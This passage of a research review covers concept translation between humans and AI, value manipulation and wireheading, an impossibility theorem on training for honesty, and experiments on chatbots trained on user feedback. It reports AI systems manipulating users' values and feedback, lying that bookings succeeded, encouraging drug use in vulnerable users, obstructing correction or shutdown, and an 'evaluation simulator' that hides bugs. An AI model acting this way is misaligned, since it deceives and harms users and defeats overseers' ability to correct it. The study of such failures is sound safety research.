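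To help her, the AI would adopt her prior as well as her utility function, so that its actions look sensible to her. Kosoy argues that it could still do better than she does because it has different observations and actions available, including the use of a programmable computer, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

The main drawback is that the loose model never changes. If it can't represent a world without ghosts, no hypothesis can describe one. Someone also has to supply the maps, and deciding which combinations of symptoms count as depression is much of the original problem. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when several hypotheses predict the same observations. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, had already found that an agent can learn rewards it can't perceive only under certain assumptions about the reward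 function.

### When translation is guaranteed

Translation would be a much safer plan if designers could tell in advance which concepts will translate. There is some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that people already share most of the candidate meanings. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that humans can recognise. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when such a match is guaranteed.

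Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that a person and an AI both make predictions about. The person explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda_H$, and the AI with its own latent variable $\Lambda_{AI}$. The theorem has three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once you know the value of that model's latent variable.
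- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda_H$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

If all three hold, $\Lambda_H$ is a function of $\Lambda_{AI}$, whatever latent variable the AI uses. By redundancy, $\Lambda_H$ is information that both parts share. By mediation, $\Lambda_{AI}$ contains everything they share, so it must contain $\Lambda_H$.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy a natural latent. They also show that, given the first two conditions, only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI could use $X_1$ as its latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. For the guarantee to hold, the person's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument it must also be a function of $X_2$, so it satisfies redundancy.

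The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are roughly independent. Any AI that predicts both chunks as well as we do, and explains what they have in common, therefore has something equivalent to temperature in its model. The conditions hold only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors.

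Depression fits these conditions less well. Let $X_1$ be a patient's sleep and $X_2$ their mood. If depression is a hidden cause of both and insomnia has no effect of its own, mediation holds. If insomnia also lowers mood directly, then among patients who are equally depressed, those who sleep badly will still tend to feel worse. Mediation then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. Adding sleep to the definition of depression would restore mediation, but then you couldn't work out the new variable from mood alone, so redundancy would fail.

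Translation may still be possible without the guarantee. A particular AI may well have something close to the human concept of depression, for example. But the other conditions are also hard to meet in the cases that matter most. People want an AI's help partly because it predicts better than they do, and where its predictions differ from theirs, the two don't meet the condition of agreeing on observables. The redundancy condition excludes anything that doesn't show up in both parts of the data. Wentworth's original worry included people who look equally happy but aren't, and a natural latent over their faces couldn't distinguish them.

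Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains a related theorem by Sam Eisenstat about whole systems of concepts. The setup is like an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, which stand for latent variables. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with anything the visitor asks. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little as possible. For example, a notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, avoids copying the same material into a separate notebook for each. Such a system of tagged notebooks is a condensation, and it is perfect when the fetched notebooks never hold more information than the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations for the same questions must approximately correspond, so people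 and AIs who organised their knowledge this well could translate between their concepts.

Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but names several limits. Some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. The theory counts only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it, which is a large omission in a model of how minds form concepts. He also finds the retrieval rule artificial. If clerks could follow instructions about which notebook to fetch, the best system would store a separate compressed answer to every question, and the shared concepts would disappear unless the theory also penalized storage.

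## Manipulation of values and of feedback

In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that an AI might do better by changing human values than by serving them, even if it had a good definition of those values, had learned them correctly and could express them in its own concepts. He distinguishes three grades of wireheading.

### Three grades of wireheading

The easy problem is that an AI might wirehead itself. Take a cleaning robot whose owner presses a reward button when the rooms are clean. If the robot picks the plan that it predicts will bring the most reward, it will choose to take the button and keep pressing it. The remedy is for the robot to score each plan with its current utility function, which here counts clean rooms. A plan that leaves the robot holding the button and the floors dirty then scores badly. So does a plan to replace the utility function with one that always gives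 a high score, because the robot judges that plan by its current function. Daniel Dewey called this design observation-utility maximisation.

The hard problem is that an AI might wirehead us. The current utility function can include uncertainty about what people want, and then it matters how they come to want it. Suppose an AI has to satisfy whatever wish a retired teacher settles on. There is a 90% chance that she will want to publish a novel, which the AI can bring about 40% of the time. Otherwise she will want a tidy garden, which it can always provide. If the AI leaves her alone, its expected score is

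$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$$

If the AI talks her into wanting the garden, its score more than doubles, to 1. It doesn't need to be hostile towards her to do this.

Armstrong pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which can give it a reason to interfere with the learning of new ones. He found a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but warned that this case may be too restrictive.

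The very hard problem is the hard problem plus the assumption that manipulation will be possible no matter what anyone does. Demski arrives at it by looking at how remedies for the hard problem fail.

### Serving the person of a particular moment

One remedy is for the AI to serve only the values the person has now, or had a moment ago when the light now reaching the AI left her. The AI can't change the values she had at that moment, so it gains nothing by giving her new values that are easier to satisfy. It would manipulate her only if doing so served the values she already had, or if it had misread them.

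The drawback is that the AI's goal changes whenever the person's wishes do. If she wants at bedtime to get up at six, but wants to sleep in when the alarm rings, the AI may hide the snooze button at night and give it back in the morning. Demski thinks this may be the best anyone can do, since the AI is only as inconsistent as she is.

Alternatively, the AI could serve the values she had when she switched it on. That goal is stable, but it makes the AI harder to correct. If she later changes her mind or tries to shut the AI down, it might manipulate or obstruct her on behalf of her earlier self. Demski notes that a correctly working system would do this only if her earlier self would endorse it. But if the AI had misread her earlier values, she might be unable to fix the mistake.

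*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes another option, the approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by how much approval that action would get and doesn't plan to maximise approval overall. Designers then have to trust the AI's learned model of human approval, and the system has to compete with others that plan ahead.

Having the AI serve the person as she is at this moment also fails if time travel is possible, because the AI could go back and make her past self easier to satisfy. This might be valuable enough for the AI to put considerable resources into time travel. Demski is less concerned that this will happen than that nothing in the AI's goal would lead it to report or fix the loophole.

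A commenter replied that time travel is harmless if the AI plans in a more natural way. The AI would start from the present state of the world, including people's values, and use a model of how the world changes to predict the result of each action. It would score every result by those present values, which the prediction never alters, so a trip to the last century to make everyone easy to please would gain nothing. The loophole appears only if the AI infers what people valued a second ago *given* that it made the trip. The commenter conceded that the safer method might misdescribe a world with time travel, where it is unclear what "the present state" would mean.

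### When the AI is part of its own standard

Holding present values fixed doesn't obviously help with another of Demski's examples. Suppose an AI aims at coherent extrapolated volition, which is whatever an idealised society would decide. The AI works out that this society would realise it is a thought experiment about how to run the real world, and would simulate that world to understand what it was deciding. The simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and control the society's decisions, the AI could get the society to choose values that are very easy to satisfy. No present state determines which values the society would choose, because they depend on a deliberation that the AI's choices can influence.

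The same can happen if designers train an AI to do what an amplified human would tell it to do at each step. If the amplified human thinks about the AI in enough detail, the AI's behaviour affects the instructions, and the AI might learn to manipulate them.

Demski doesn't insist that these particular failures are worth worrying about. Designers might assume that time travel is impossible, or find a way to keep the AI's copy out of the idealised society. He wants to know what it would mean to be aligned with someone you could manipulate, without manipulating them, and he doubts that a perfect answer exists.

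The best proposal Demski has seen, which he thinks came from Armstrong, is to delete the manipulative causal paths from the AI's model before the AI decides. In the retired teacher's case, the AI would cut the path from its advice to her wishes. It would then assume a 90% chance that she wants the novel, whatever it says. Talking her into wanting the garden and working only on that would score 0.1, and leaving her alone would still score 0.46.

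Demski sees three difficulties:

- Someone has to say which paths are manipulative. Telling the teacher how few novels get published may change her mind, and it may also be what an honest adviser would do.
- The result depends heavily on the AI's prior beliefs. In the extreme case, people adopt any value the AI suggests. Their values with the path deleted are then a mixture of everything the AI might have told them to want, weighted by how likely it was to do so.
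- The AI ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist. Suppose it must not manipulate Sally, its creator, who is in a room with Ben. They hear the same messages and are equally easy to sway, but the AI's model treats Sally as immune. It might praise the seaside so that Ben goes on holiday, and count on Sally to stay and mind the office. In fact they both leave.

Another commenter suggested defining manipulation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, the statistical boundary between the person and their surroundings. This might help with the first difficulty, but the definition would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary conversation, which also crosses the boundary. It would also not address the case of Sally and Ben.

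### Bridges and things labelled as bridges

An AI also has to learn from feedback, which has a similar weakness. *Stable Pointers to Value II* illustrates this with a case where people use labelled examples to teach an AI to build bridges.

If the AI learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images, it can trigger that recognition by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Its trainers can add such videos as negative examples, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the AI keeps learning after the part that recognises bridges has stopped learning.

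A better design has the AI first learn a model of the physical world, only to predict well, and then learn which states of that model count as building a bridge. The video now doesn't count because it involves no physical bridge. If its model of physics later changes, the AI can relearn the category from the original examples, which helps somewhat with ontology mismatch.

But the people who label the examples are also part of the physical world, so the AI could learn that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as building a bridge". This concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. If the labellers got 3 of 1,000 examples wrong, the intended concept matches 997 labels and the unwanted one matches all 1,000. If they made no mistakes, the two tie. Negative examples don't rule out the unwanted concept, because it also excludes anything the labellers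 marked as "not a bridge".

Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. People would call it a bridge, but under the unwanted hypothesis it would not be one. This requires the AI to explain its model in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem. When a commenter said the second design ought to work, Demski said he shared the intuition but thought this kind of failure required a different feedback loop.

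### An impossibility theorem for training on behaviour

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty. They study how to train a capable AI to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Their model is a causal diagram of the facts, the AI's answers and the score each answer earns. The score can depend only on what the developers observe.

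An answer is honest if it gives the value the AI considers most likely, and truthful if it gives the actual value. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes a call that is honest but not truthful. For an AI with enough capability and information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train for honesty.

The trouble is that an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Suppose an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. Let $D$ be the AI's answer, $Y$ the truth and $E$ the engineer's opinion. The AI could be pursuing either of two goals:

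$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{U} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the engineer is always right during training, $E = Y$ in every case, and both goals produce the same answers. The answers differ when the AI reviews code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest AI reports the bug, while an AI with the second goal, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says the code is fine.

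They prove two theorems about this. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible training score is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method does not favor any AI over others that perform equally well.

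These match the two cases in the bridge example, one with 3 wrong labels and one with none. The unwanted goals differ slightly, since Demski's concerns the labels people actually gave, while the evaluation simulator predicts what an evaluator would say.

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how often such training goes wrong. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest AIs for some other reason, perhaps by examining their internal workings.

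Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI share the same set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, which sets aside ontology mismatch. They ask what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its world-model. Demski's AI with no concept of depression is in this position. The theorem therefore describes a difficulty that would remain even if translation between human and AI concepts worked perfectly.

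### Does reward become the goal?

A shard theorist who commented on Demski's post questioned whether the wireheading argument applies to most AI systems. Reward changes an agent during training, but the resulting agent needn't care about reward or even have a concept of it. Similarly, someone who was praised for sharing while growing up may care about other people rather than about praise.

Demski replied that wireheading is one example of a more general failure, in which a system takes what the feedback is meant to teach too literally as whatever generates the feedback. Training that evaluates only outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that models the feedback process. In the commenter's terms, a shard that models the feedback gets excellent scores, so the feedback will never discourage it, while shards with better aims may lose out whenever the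 feedback is wrong.

This answers part of the objection. Demski says only that training won't remove such shards if they form, and the commenter could reply that they rarely do. The theorem doesn't settle this either, so the question is partly empirical.

### Experiments with user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from 128,000 prompts and covered therapy, booking travel, advice on risky actions and politics.

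Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through. In another therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and treat everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no worse than before training.

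Two countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better overall, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

Most of this is manipulation of feedback, not values. The advice setting is closer to the retired teacher's case. Users were undecided, and the chatbot learned to steer them towards the risky choice, after which they gave higher ratings. However, Williams and colleagues had programmed users to enjoy that choice, and they call the setup unrealistic.

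In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. Larger models exploited them less in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in advice and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after they told the model that it was a therapist, stated outright that some users were vulnerable, and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for validation.

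Safety training mattered too. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method reinforces only responses that a model already produces, so if a model rarely produces harmful responses, the method has few of them to reinforce.

This gives the shard theorist some support. Safe answers could also earn high ratings in the therapy setting, and what a model learned depended on its starting habits as well as on the reward. But those habits didn't reliably protect users, and nobody could have spotted the problem in advance from the models' first responses. The users were again simulated, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

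Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is weaker evidence about what user feedback teaches. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy arises mainly before training on human preferences.

Feedback can train the wrong behaviour even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to give at the end of a conversation. In the most heavily optimised version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The researchers suggest also requiring a high helpfulness score. This would probably stop the goodbyes, but the helpfulness score is also an approximate measure.

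### Feedback on how a system thinks

Demski would rather have the system treat all feedback as a proxy for what people value, with no score or human judgement taken as definitive. People could then give process-level feedback, telling the system that a way of thinking is good or bad.

The cleaning robot could conclude that reward comes from the button or from cleaning. The first usually predicts reward slightly better, so ordinary training favours it. With process-level feedback, the owner could tell the robot that the second is the better way to think about the task, and this could outweigh the small loss in accuracy. People could likewise tell an AI that it has misunderstood its goal if it tries to manipulate them.

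Because this feedback depends on more than behaviour, the 2026 theorem doesn't rule it out. But fallible people still have to give it, and a system might learn to think in whatever way its overseers approve of. Demski's wider agenda tries to allow for this. *Learning Normativity* uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak English well although nobody can state all its rules, and the rules people do state don't quite fit.

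*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* sets out what a system would need:

- **No final authority.** The system treats no loss function and no piece of feedback as perfect.
- **Uncertain and reinterpretable feedback.** People can say how sure they are, and the system can later decide that a whole class of feedback meant something else, for example because the people giving it shared a bias.
- **Learning at every level.** The system learns what people value, how to learn what they value, and so on upwards. People can comment on only a few levels, so lessons have to carry over from one level to another.
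- **Feedback on the whole process.** People can judge the entire chain of thinking behind an output, including the parts that evaluate other parts.
- **Generalisation.** The system extends people's judgements to new patterns of thought, because nobody can check every one.

Simple designs fail to meet all these requirements at once. A Bayesian system can delete a hypothesis that people reject, but it learns nothing about similar hypotheses from doing so. Adding a second level that learns which hypotheses people reject solves that problem, but then nobody checks the second level, which may be as flawed as the first.

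Demski therefore wants hypotheses that include judgments of one another and of themselves, and he finds this hard to formalise. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally likely, and the system observes something twice as likely under A. By Bayes' rule, A rises to 2/3 and B falls to 1/3. But if A also implies that B is a bad way of thinking, then trusting A more seems to require trusting B even less. If B includes judgments of A, those now count for less, which changes the trust in A again. Bayes' rule does not account for these secondary effects, and it is unclear where they should stop. The system's trust in a hypothesis could even depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis.

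One commenter thought a few people working part-time for several years could solve this, perhaps with a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, including the component itself. Demski agreed that the recursion alone might not be a long-term obstacle. He was more worried about meeting all the requirements at once, since solutions to individual requirements might not work together. He also assumes people have tools for seeing what a system is thinking, and acknowledges that building them is a separate challenge.

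Demski's attempt at a formal version, recursive quantilizers, falls short on reinterpretable feedback and may not achieve process-level feedback either. A researcher who signs as Jérémy, reviewing the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, adds that a system that judges its own thinking would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. He also says that two such systems might never agree about what people's feedback meant.
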